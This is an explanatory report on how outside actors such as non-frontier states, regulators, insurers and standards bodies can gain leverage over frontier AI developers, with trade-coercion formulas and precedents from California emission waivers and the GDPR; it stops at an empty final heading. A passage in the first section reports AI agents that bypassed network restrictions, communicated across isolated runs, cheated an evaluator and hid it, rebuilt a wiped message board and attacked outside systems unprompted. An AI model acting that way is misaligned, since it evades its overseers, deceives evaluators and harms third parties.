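# What a given state, regulator, insurer, buyer or standards body can influence in frontier AI development

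## The parts of AI development and the actors who try to shape them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. At the end of 2026, nearly all of them work in the United States or China. A governance actor is any body that tries to shape AI development or use from outside these companies, whether a state, a regulator, a standards body, an insurer or a public buyer. Most governance actors don't govern the places where developers build frontier systems.

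A ministry in a country that hosts no frontier developer (a non-frontier state, which much of the literature calls a "middle power") might have one year, a small budget and a minister who wants AI development to go more safely. It could not afford to compete with the frontier developers. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, puts the expected capital spending of five American companies in 2026 above $700 billion. The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centres, come to about 30 billion euros of public and private money in all. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers such countries four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. All four concern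 how much control a country keeps over the AI it uses, whereas the ministry wants to know whether it can change what a company in San Francisco does.

### The September 2026 statements on pace

Leaders of frontier AI companies have called for slower development, which gives outsiders a reason to ask which parts of it they can influence. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that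 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also trains frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details were unsettled.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that each company can slow itself but none can slow the others. Its summary, "none of them can slow down alone", is too strong if taken literally, but a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its place and leave the world no safer. Anthropic took the first step of Amodei's plan by itself when it gave outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. The second step, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, needs the whole industry, and the third needs agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break American antitrust law.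 *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that executives have therefore said they would need the government's consent.

Not everyone took the statements at face value. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several American states. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not join it. Still, people who believe the developers and people who distrust them both need an outside party that can bind more than one company.

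The developers mostly looked to the US government to act, and a ministry in another country has no obvious part in their plans. In July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency with power to block a model's release, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. By November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic and a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei then proposed legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

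### Eight parts of the AI trajectory

AI development has at least eight parts, and an actor may have strong influence over one and none over another. "Influencing AI" is therefore too broad a goal to plan for.

- Pace is how fast the best models gain capability. OpenAI lowered its own pace for a time when it paused parts of its frontier work after the Hugging Face attack.
- Who leads is a matter of which companies and countries have the best models. South Korea's science ministry, working from a list of notable models, credits the United States with 59 in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight.
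- Safety practice covers the ways in which a developer tests, monitors and restrains its models. Anthropic's embedded evaluators belong here.
- Model security is the protection of a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the file has the model without having paid to train it.
- Internal use is what a developer does with a model inside the company, such as having it write the code for its successor.
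- Release is the decision to let outsiders have a model, and which outsiders. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone until the government lifted the controls.
- Uses are what customers do with a model once they have it. A health regulator may forbid hospitals to let one read X-rays without a doctor.
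- Who bears losses is settled by law, contract and insurance. After the attack on Hugging Face somebody had to pay for the repairs, and it could have been the developer, the victim or an insurer.

Internal use needs separate treatment from release because most ordinary controls apply when a product changes hands. A safety rule for goods applies when a company puts them on the market, and a buyer can set conditions only on what it buys. A model that only its developer uses is never sold, and a developer may reserve its strongest model for internal use. Days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved a result for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That model had no customers, so customer contracts and complaints could not have restrained its use.

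Models can also do damage without being sold. The agents that reached Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations between May and July 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, describe how the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' live systems.

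Developers' internal use of their models also speeds up AI development. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, so a regulator who blocks a release may delay the product while the developer keeps the gain in research speed. Release rules can still affect the pace of development, but indirectly and with a delay, because developers train models to sell them eventually and revenue from one generation helps pay for the next.

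### From lithography machine to customer

AI models reach customers through a long supply chain, and at several stages buyers have few sellers to choose from. A supply is a chokepoint when many depend on it, it has few substitutes, and new suppliers face high barriers to entry.

The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Firms in Europe, Japan and South Korea supply much of the related equipment and materials, including optics, measuring equipment and wafers. The most important chip factories that use ASML's machines belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and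 Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and nearly all packaging of advanced AI chips happens in Taiwan.

American companies dominate the design of finished chips. Nvidia is the largest seller, and four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia disclosures compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Google designs its own processors, and Epoch AI estimates that because of them it held more compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) than any other company at the end of 2025.

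Figures for the concentration of compute measure three different things, the first of which is location. Of all the AI compute delivered since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of computing power, because Chinese companies depend more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) lists only three Chinese sites among the top 60.

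Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use is much less concentrated. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used 10 to 15% of the world's supply, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used and rented the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Renting puts another party, usually American, between the chip and the model. That may change, because the developers have started to build their own capacity, as *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes.

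Hosting chips does not give a country control over them. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors to train models for robots and factories. Brookings points out that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction because its processors are American.

The next link is the trained model. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts data in which the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them at little cost. A regulator can bar a company from selling a model but has no practical way to recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Customers are the last link, and the only one that exists in every country.

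### Seven channels for an outsider

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 400 research questions. One is what levers exist for controlling AI development besides compute and security. The cases in the literature suggest seven channels, and only the first works mainly through hardware.

Control over supply is the bluntest means of influence. A state whose companies make something that developers need can affect the pace of development and who leads it by withholding that product or attaching conditions to it. The targeted state can respond with restrictions of its own. Brookings expects that Washington might respond to even a mild joint effort by non-frontier states by placing conditions on advanced processors or tightening the terms of cloud contracts.

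A jurisdiction with many paying customers can influence developers who want to sell there by making compliance a condition of market access, as the European Union does with its AI Act. This most directly affects release, but it also affects safety practice when a company finds it cheaper to behave the same way everywhere than to run two versions. A developer's home jurisdiction, the state or country where it is incorporated, is based or does its main work, can influence it whether or not it sells anything. Authorities there can give the company orders about a model that nobody outside has seen, which makes home jurisdiction the most direct way to influence internal use.

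A government can also act as a customer and write terms into its contracts, though a seller can turn a contract down. An insurer charges more for a practice it considers dangerous, or refuses cover, and a hospital or developer that cannot go without cover has to adjust. Technical standards specify things like how to test a model or document a failure, but nobody has to follow one until a law, a contract or an insurer refers to it. The standards body that Hassabis proposed would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become conditions for entering the market.

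The last of the seven channels is expertise, the ability to find something out and be believed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei drew on its findings when he argued for a slower pace. Such experts can investigate, warn and publish, but at most developers they cannot stop anything. This is probably the cheapest channel for the ministry to enter, since a few good evaluators cost little compared with a data centre. It also depends more than the others on a developer's willingness to give evaluators access.

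### Leverage and influence

An actor can have a channel without changing anything through it. Leverage is the ability to make another party act differently because refusing would leave that party worse off. Influence is the change that follows, compared with what would have happened without the actor.

Leverage and influence don't always go together. South Korea has leverage over AI developers because its companies make the memory chips that every large AI data centre needs. Brookings advises countries in that position not to use their leverage to apply pressure, and a government that follows this advice may never turn that leverage into influence. METR, by contrast, controls no supply or market, but its report helped influence the head of a frontier developer. Influence can also have wider effects than intended, as in June 2026, when an American order about foreigners also cut off American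 users.

Estimates of influence most often go wrong in the comparison with what would have happened anyway. Suppose the ministry had persuaded its parliament in October 2026 to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer selling in the country. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised that step in September. Their compliance would have looked like a success, but the law would have changed little at either company that autumn. Its influence would have come from holding the two companies to their promise after attention had moved on, and from its effect on any developer that had made no such promise.

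## How to estimate an actor's leverage

A ministry that wants to know how much leverage it has over a frontier developer has to start by estimating what the developer would lose by refusing its demands. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the Second World War, mostly in cases where governments threaten other governments or foreign firms with a loss of trade. The same reasoning applies to an insurer that might refuse cover or a regulator that might close a market.

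### Power from trade dependence

When the economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), he had in mind how Germany had used trade to press its neighbours before the Second World War. Two countries that trade with each other both gain, but one would usually suffer more if the trade stopped. The country that would suffer less can demand concessions in return for continuing. Hirschman thought that small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power, and he devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. Economists still use the index, mostly to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry.

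*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives a precise account of leverage over a foreign firm or government, which it calls power. The target compares accepting the demand and keeping its trade with refusing and taking the punishment. It refuses if accepting would leave it worse off, so a threat that would cost a company $1 billion can't make it give up $2 billion. An actor can raise this limit by making the punishment worse or by adding a reward for compliance.

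### The cost of losing a supply

The size of the punishment depends mainly on two numbers. The first, w, is the share of the target's spending on an input that the actor could cut off. The second, s, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the target switches between suppliers. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the target shifts the ratio of its purchases by about s percent toward the other supplier. A high s means that suppliers are nearly interchangeable.

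Economists usually assume that s stays the same however much the target buys from each supplier. Under that assumption the cost of one unit of the combined input, P, follows from the suppliers' prices p and from weights a, which reflect how useful each supplier's product is:

P^(1−s) = a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …

Each supplier's share of the target's spending equals its own term divided by the whole sum. The suppliers that the actor controls therefore make up a fraction w of the sum. Cutting them off has the same effect as raising their prices to infinity. When s is above 1, the exponent 1−s is negative, so an infinite price turns their terms into zero and leaves 1−w of the original sum. Solving for P gives the result:

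new unit cost ÷ old unit cost = (1−w)^(−1/(s−1))

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this expression for the price of a basket of foreign inputs. With s = 3, the multiplier is 1 divided by the square root of the remaining share.

| Share of supply cut off | Share that remains | Unit cost afterwards, with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 4.5 times as high |
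| 85% | 15% | 2.6 times as high |
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 times as high |
| 20% | 80% | 1.1 times as high |

The symbol σ has two meanings in the 2026 paper, which matters to anyone checking the formula against it. In the paper's opening model, σ is an exponent in the production function and the elasticity is 1/(1−σ), so an elasticity of 3 appears as σ = 2/3. In the later section that measures power, σ is the elasticity itself.

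The elasticity can matter as much as the share. Clayton and colleagues use a value of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. If a target lost 90% of its foreign supply, their formula implies that the foreign goods basket would become about 1.6 times as expensive and the financial basket about 19 times. The target could then reduce the harm by turning to domestic suppliers, which their full measure takes into account. Even with this adjustment, they find that finance supplies a large part of American power, although most countries spend little on it.

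As s falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and at 1 or below the target can't produce at all without the input, however little it used to spend on it. High-bandwidth memory is close to this case, because an AI processor can't work without memory and extra processors don't make up for the lack of it. But one company's memory chips can replace another's fairly well. South Korea's leverage appears overwhelming if the calculation assumes the loss of all memory, which would stop production of AI processors. Seoul alone could withhold only Korean memory, and buyers would then compete for what Micron makes in the United States and elsewhere. The right calculation for a threat by Seoul alone therefore shows strong leverage rather than overwhelming leverage.

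The value of s also rises with time. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), power over a chokepoint depends on stocks in hand, the cost of switching, the months a buyer needs to approve a new supplier and the years a supplier needs to build a factory. A company may also have to rewrite software and retrain engineers before it can use a different chip. Clayton and colleagues focus on the medium run, when a target can rearrange its purchases but can't build a new industry. An estimate should use a much lower s for the first month of a cut-off and a higher one for the tenth year.

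A company's market share counts as a state's share only where the state can tell the company what to do. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, points out that this kind of power works through export licences, whereas ordinary market power works through prices. A state with jurisdiction over a central supplier can also find out from it who is buying what.

### Why a small alternative removes so much power

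In the model, the target's loss grows with the logarithm of the cost multiplier. By that measure, a supplier whose market share falls from 95% to 85% loses nearly as much power as one whose share falls from 85% to 50%, whatever the value of s. This is because the first drop triples the supply that the target could still reach, from 5% to 15%, and the second multiplies it by 3.3, from 15% to 50%.

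An earlier draft, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024), applies this to a possible rival to the Western-controlled financial system. The United States would lose more power as the rival grew from 1% to 10% of the market than as it grew from 10% to 50%. Most of the power lost in that first stage would disappear rather than pass to the rival, because a supplier with a tenth of the market has little power of its own.

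Clayton, Coppola and colleagues report that before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia cut the share of its imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies from 94% to 84%. They estimate that this roughly halved those countries' financial power over Russia, and they think it helps explain why the later sanctions had a muted effect. The halving comes from their model, though, and other things also protected Russia, including its oil sales to China and India.

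A coalition of chokepoint states may therefore depend on its smallest member. Suppose countries that together supply 95% of some material agree to cut a target off, and the smallest of them supplies 10% of the total. With s = 3, the material then costs the target 4.5 times as much as before, but only 2.6 times as much if the smallest country drops out. That country can bargain hard with its partners or sell to the target at a high price.

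Threats also lose force with use, because a target that expects one will shift its purchases beforehand. Clayton and colleagues (2025) find that promises of a benefit cause less of this shifting. A state that wants to keep its leverage over developers for an emergency therefore has reason not to threaten them over small things.

### Dependence in both directions

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, use a measure closer to Hirschman's original idea. They take one country's dependence on imports from another and subtract the reverse dependence, because the target can retaliate. They give more weight to products that are hard to replace. On this measure, Taiwan has considerable power over many countries because of its semiconductors, although its economy is not especially large.

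For a single product, Liu and Yang approximate the loss as w/(s−1), while the formula above gives ln(1/(1−w))/(s−1). At a share w of 5%, the two are almost equal, with numerators of 0.050 and 0.051, but at 95% the numerators are 0.95 and 3.0. Their approximation therefore works for ordinary trade, in which most shares are small, but greatly understates the power of a near-monopolist such as ASML.

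Liu and Yang also checked whether power has visible effects by comparing trade data for 2001 to 2021 with 19 million recorded events between governments, from requests for meetings to military threats. When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), contacts between them rose by 38% on average in the following year. This supports the claim that leverage gets an actor a hearing, but doesn't show that it wins concessions. Liu and Yang write that they can't judge the results of the talks because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

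Liu and Yang's measure covers a seller's threat to stop selling, but a regulator usually threatens to stop a company from selling. In a competitive market, losing the right to sell does an exporter little harm, though Liu and Yang accept that the harm is greater where sellers charge well above their costs. Frontier developers are probably closer to that case, since they spend heavily on training before they earn anything and have few rivals. The threat is still weak if other buyers are waiting, because a developer short of computing capacity could use the capacity freed by a closed market to serve customers elsewhere.

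### When a target complies

The loss from a threat matters only if the target believes in the threat. A simple condition puts the two together. A target complies when

c < q × L

where c is the cost of doing what the actor asks, L is the loss if the actor carries out the threat, and q is the probability, in the target's eyes, that it will. Clayton and colleagues leave q out of their formulas, but they discuss why it may be low. Threats usually hurt the party that makes them. A state that stops selling a product has to find other buyers, perhaps at a lower price, and may back down when the moment comes. On the other hand, a state that backs down once teaches every later target to ignore it, so it may punish one company at a loss to keep its credibility with the rest.

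The actor's own losses include those from retaliation that widens the dispute. A large country can retaliate in an unrelated field. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) calls threats that combine several relationships "joint threats" and treats the ability to make them as the main source of a great power's strength. In early 2025, the United States threatened Colombia with 25% tariffs unless it let military aircraft carrying deported migrants land. A government that fined an American developer could face tariffs on its cars or wine.

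It could also lose the models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), almost every state except the United States and China gets its frontier AI through online interfaces and cloud services, which the supplier can switch off. When the American directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models, businesses using them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. Washington then made exceptions for trusted partners, so it can reward friendly countries with access. A country without access would be worse at defending its computer networks, while attackers might still get near-frontier models through ordinary accounts.

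### A regulator with 15% of a developer's revenue

An actor's leverage depends heavily on what it demands. In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $40 billion a year, 15% of it in one regulator's market, and the regulator threatens to bar its sales there for a year. The developer would lose $6 billion in revenue but save $3 billion in running costs, so L is $3 billion.

The regulator first asks for extra safety tests that cost $50 million, then for a three-month worldwide delay of the next model. The developer expects the model to add $12 billion a year in revenue, so the delay would cost it $3 billion in sales, or $1.5 billion after running costs. It also expects to lose a tenth of its existing business to rivals for a year, which would cost another $2 billion after running costs, for a total of $3.5 billion. A delay only in the regulator's market would cost 15% of that.

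| Demand | Cost to the developer | Lowest q at which it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | $50 million | just under 2% |
| Three-month delay in the regulator's market | $525 million | about 18% |
| Three-month delay worldwide | $3.5 billion | none |

The developer will run the tests even if it thinks the regulator is almost certainly bluffing, but it will refuse the worldwide delay even if it is sure the regulator will follow through. Whether it accepts the local delay depends on escalation. It accepts if it sees a 20% chance that the regulator will follow through. If its home government then threatens tariffs, and the developer lowers that estimate to 5%, it accepts only the tests.

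The result depends heavily on two assumptions, the length of the ban and whether rivals face the same demand. A five-year ban would raise L to about $15 billion, and the worldwide delay would be worth accepting once q reached about 23%. The cost of delay would fall if the regulator made the same demand of every developer in its market, because rivals who also had to wait couldn't take customers. The remaining cost would be $1.5 billion, and the required q for the one-year ban would be 50%. This only works if all the serious rivals need the market, since a rival with few sales there could ignore the rule and take the customers.

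### Rules that spread without a threat

Sometimes a company follows one jurisdiction's rules in places where they don't bind it, simply because that is easier. This is de facto diffusion. When other governments copy the rule into their own law, it is de jure diffusion. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls both of them the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the European Union. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for a jurisdiction to set rules for the world through its market:

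- It has a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to leave.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to write and enforce rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- It regulates something inelastic, which here means something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
- Companies find it unattractive to divide their production or conduct between markets.

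Bradford thought in 2021 that only the European Union met all five conditions. The last condition, that a company doesn't divide its business between markets, explains why some EU rules spread and others don't. Bradford's reasons for not dividing may be legal, as with a global merger, because companies can't complete it in one country and abandon it in another. They may be technical, if engineers can't separate the service for one market from the rest, or economic, if one version for everybody costs less than two. Some companies also want the same reputation everywhere.

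Some AI rules are much more divisible than others, meaning that a developer can more easily follow them in one country alone. A developer that changes how it trains a model changes it for all customers, unless it pays for a second training run. Similarly, a developer that runs a safety test for one country has tested the model for every market. But a developer can offer a service in some countries and not others, so rules about release dates and uses are easy to confine to one country. In the invented example, the regulator could get a local delay, but market pressure would not make it worldwide.

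### Five questions for each actor

The formula, the bargaining condition and Bradford's conditions lead to five questions.

1. **Which part of the AI trajectory would change?** *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes states without a frontier developer as unable to regulate the creation of models but able to affect how companies deploy them and what developers must demonstrate. A good answer names the part and the change, such as "two more weeks of testing before release".
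2. **Through which channel?** The answer includes whom to press. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, argue that firms can be easier targets than their governments, because a firm gives less weight to what its concession does to the rest of its country. A government, however, can reach firms that the actor can't.
3. **At what cost to the target?** This needs both the cost of compliance and the loss from refusal, since a large loss is no use to an actor whose demand costs more.
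4. **At what cost to the actor after escalation?** The first round of retaliation is often the cheapest. The estimate should include trade, finance, security and access to AI models.
5. **Compared with what counterfactual?** The developer may have planned the change already, or a rival may undo its effect. Evidence can mislead in the other direction too: as Clayton, Coppola and colleagues point out, a target that gives in early leaves little trace of the threat.

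### What the estimates leave out

The numbers will be rough because they are sensitive to the elasticity, s, which Clayton and colleagues call notoriously hard to estimate even for ordinary trade. Losing 90% of a supply makes the input ten times as expensive if s is 2, but only 1.6 times as expensive if s is 6. For AI inputs, a range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, and the ranking of demands from cheap to expensive will usually be more reliable than the amounts.

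In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticised his own 1945 book for relying on economic calculations and ignoring the more basic forces that dependence itself sets off. The weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants control. It may also pay closer attention, because a great power has to deal with the whole world while a small country can put its best diplomats on one relationship. Similarly, a small ministry that spends a year on one clause in one company's safety policy may have more influence than its country's market share would suggest.

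A threat raises the expected loss from refusal, while a good argument lowers c by convincing the developer that compliance is worth more. If METR convinces a company that its monitoring has a gap, the company may fix it without any threat. Trade data don't show this kind of persuasion, so interviews with the people involved, such as those about the Dutch negotiations over lithography exports, can be better evidence.

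The cost to a developer of meeting a request also depends on when the request is made. A developer can add a test cheaply while it is planning a training run. Once it has announced a release date and promised the model to customers, the same test may cost it weeks of sales. An actor with little leverage may therefore do best by asking before the developer has made these commitments.

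## Earlier rules that spread across borders, and one that was withdrawn

AI laws are too new to show how far a rule can spread across borders, but older rules on car exhaust, personal data and airline emissions have had time to succeed or fail. California's limits on car exhaust spread to other states for three decades before Congress revoked some of them. The European Union's data protection law led many countries to change their own laws and, less consistently, led companies to change their products. The EU withdrew its emissions charge on intercontinental flights before any airline had to pay it.

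### California's car emission limits

California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting limits for new cars, to spare carmakers a patchwork of rules, but California's members of Congress negotiated an exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), a state qualifies for the exception only if it had adopted emission standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. California must get a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can enforce a new standard. The EPA must grant the waiver unless California's reasoning is arbitrary, the state has no compelling need for the standard, or the standard conflicts with federal law on matters such as feasibility and lead time. California has received more than 100 waivers. By May 2025 the EPA had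 refused one request, in 2008, and withdrawn one waiver, in 2019.

Congress also let other states adopt California's limits if they copied them exactly and gave carmakers at least two years' notice. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of limits in the United States, California's and the federal one. New York followed California from the 1993 model year and Massachusetts from 1995, according to the California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2021). California alone accounted for 11% of new car sales, according to the same table. By 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of its standards, and together with California they accounted for 39.7% of new registrations, more than three times California's share alone.

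The political scientist David Vogel called this pattern the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). A carmaker facing strict emission limits in a large market must build cleaner cars or give up the market. Once it has paid for the cleaner design, it gains if its rivals have to pay too, so it has less reason to oppose strict limits at home and may lobby for them. In the 1980s, German makers of large cars, which already fitted catalytic converters to their exports to the United States, supported strict European limits. French and Italian makers of small cars, which sold little in America, opposed them. *Liberal Environmentalism*, a history of the European standards, adds that many carmakers wanted common limits because these allowed larger production runs and held competitors to the same rules. By about 2013, 67 countries, 36 of them developing, had adopted developed countries' emission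 standards without any treaty requiring it. Developing countries that exported more cars to strict markets tended to have stricter limits.

For years, though, carmakers sold a California version and a "49-state" version of the same model. In the late 1990s they agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide, and in return several north-eastern states held off from adopting California's programme. In this case the prospect of de jure diffusion, with more states copying the law, led to de facto diffusion, with companies changing their products everywhere.

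### Congress revokes the waivers

A later California rule, Advanced Clean Cars II, phases out the sale of new petrol cars by 2035 by requiring a rising share of electric and other zero-emission models. A carmaker can't meet this quota by fitting a device to every car, because the result depends on what customers buy. It can also send its electric cars to California and its petrol cars to Texas. Compliance cost more than before, and the savings from using a single design for all states no longer helped.

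Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied Washington for relief. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets both houses cancel a recent federal rule by simple majority if the president signs. Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025) explains that the agency may not then issue a new rule in "substantially the same form". On 12 June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three waivers, which covered Advanced Clean Cars II, a quota for zero-emission trucks and limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025). The Senate had passed the resolutions even though, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Signs Illegal Attack on California's Clean Car Authority* (2025), Congress's auditors and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that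 a waiver is not a rule and so falls outside the Act.

California and ten other states sued the same day. The court heard the federal government's motion to dismiss in February 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's case record, *Vehicle Emissions Standards*. The challenge was still pending in November.

In June 2026 the EPA tried to widen the revocation by sending Congress four more waivers (Holland & Knight, 2026), one of which dated from 2009. A federal judge blocked the move on 2 September in a preliminary ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). She objected that the EPA called the waivers "rules" when dealing with Congress but ignored what that label would mean elsewhere. Senior Republican senators have asked an appeals court to overturn the decision, but the Senate has effectively run out of time to use the fast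 procedure on these four waivers, according to Shepardson (2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

The bargaining condition in the previous section gave a target two choices, to comply or to refuse and take the loss. The carmakers could also ask a higher authority to remove the threat. Their loss from refusal, L, remained large because they could hardly abandon 40% of the American market, but q, the probability that California would be able to carry out its threat, fell sharply once Congress acted. The size of the coalition did not protect California, because every state that had copied the cancelled standards relied on California's waiver, and Congress could therefore block them all at once. A larger coalition also gave the carmakers more to gain from congressional action.

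Agreements with individual companies don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on a waiver. In 2019, when the first Trump administration was challenging California's authority, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the state to cut their cars' emissions nationwide. California got less than its full standards from these four companies, and nothing from General Motors and Toyota, which sided with the federal government in court.

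### What companies changed because of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data and gives people rights to see, correct and delete it. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The law also binds companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people there. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates this legal reach from voluntary adoption, because writers often call both the Brussels effect. For example, an American shop is obeying the law when it lets a customer in Lyon delete her data, while offering the same right to a customer in Dallas is voluntary, which is known as de facto diffusion.

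Large companies reacted to the GDPR in different ways. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which took them out of the law's reach. The *Los Angeles Times* and several other American newspapers blocked European readers.

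One explanation, from Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, in Competition Policy International's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), is that a company looks bad if it gives a benefit only to Europeans, but people elsewhere don't complain about being spared an annoyance. Several of the largest technology companies have followed at least parts of the GDPR everywhere, yet Meta offered its paid alternative to targeted advertising only in Europe. Similarly, Apple dropped its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger, but Microsoft sold the version of Windows without its media player only in Europe, and Google changed its shopping results only there. The cost of separate versions probably mattered too, since a connector is part of the hardware, while a search page can change with the user's location.

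The GDPR also had an advantage that a rule for frontier developers may lack. Serving one more user costs a website almost nothing, so leaving Europe doesn't help a company earn more elsewhere to make up for the lost revenue. Meta earned 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%, according to Competition Policy International. An AI developer short of computing capacity could recover part of the loss by using the capacity that had served Europe for customers elsewhere.

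Studies of many companies have had mixed results. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months afterwards. They counted each site's requests to outside companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, which often collect data about visitors. Requests fell substantially, even at sites that the law did not bind. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter compared the privacy policies of several hundred American online services before and after the GDPR applied and found that many treated European and American customers differently.

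The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of a website. A tracking tool sits in code that every visitor loads, so a site owner who removes it for Europeans may find it simplest to remove it for everyone. A company that promises a right to delete data can limit that right to people with European addresses. Neither study shows how lasting or how deep the change was. Peukert and colleagues observed only the first six months, and companies may not do what their privacy policies promise.

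### How other governments copied the GDPR

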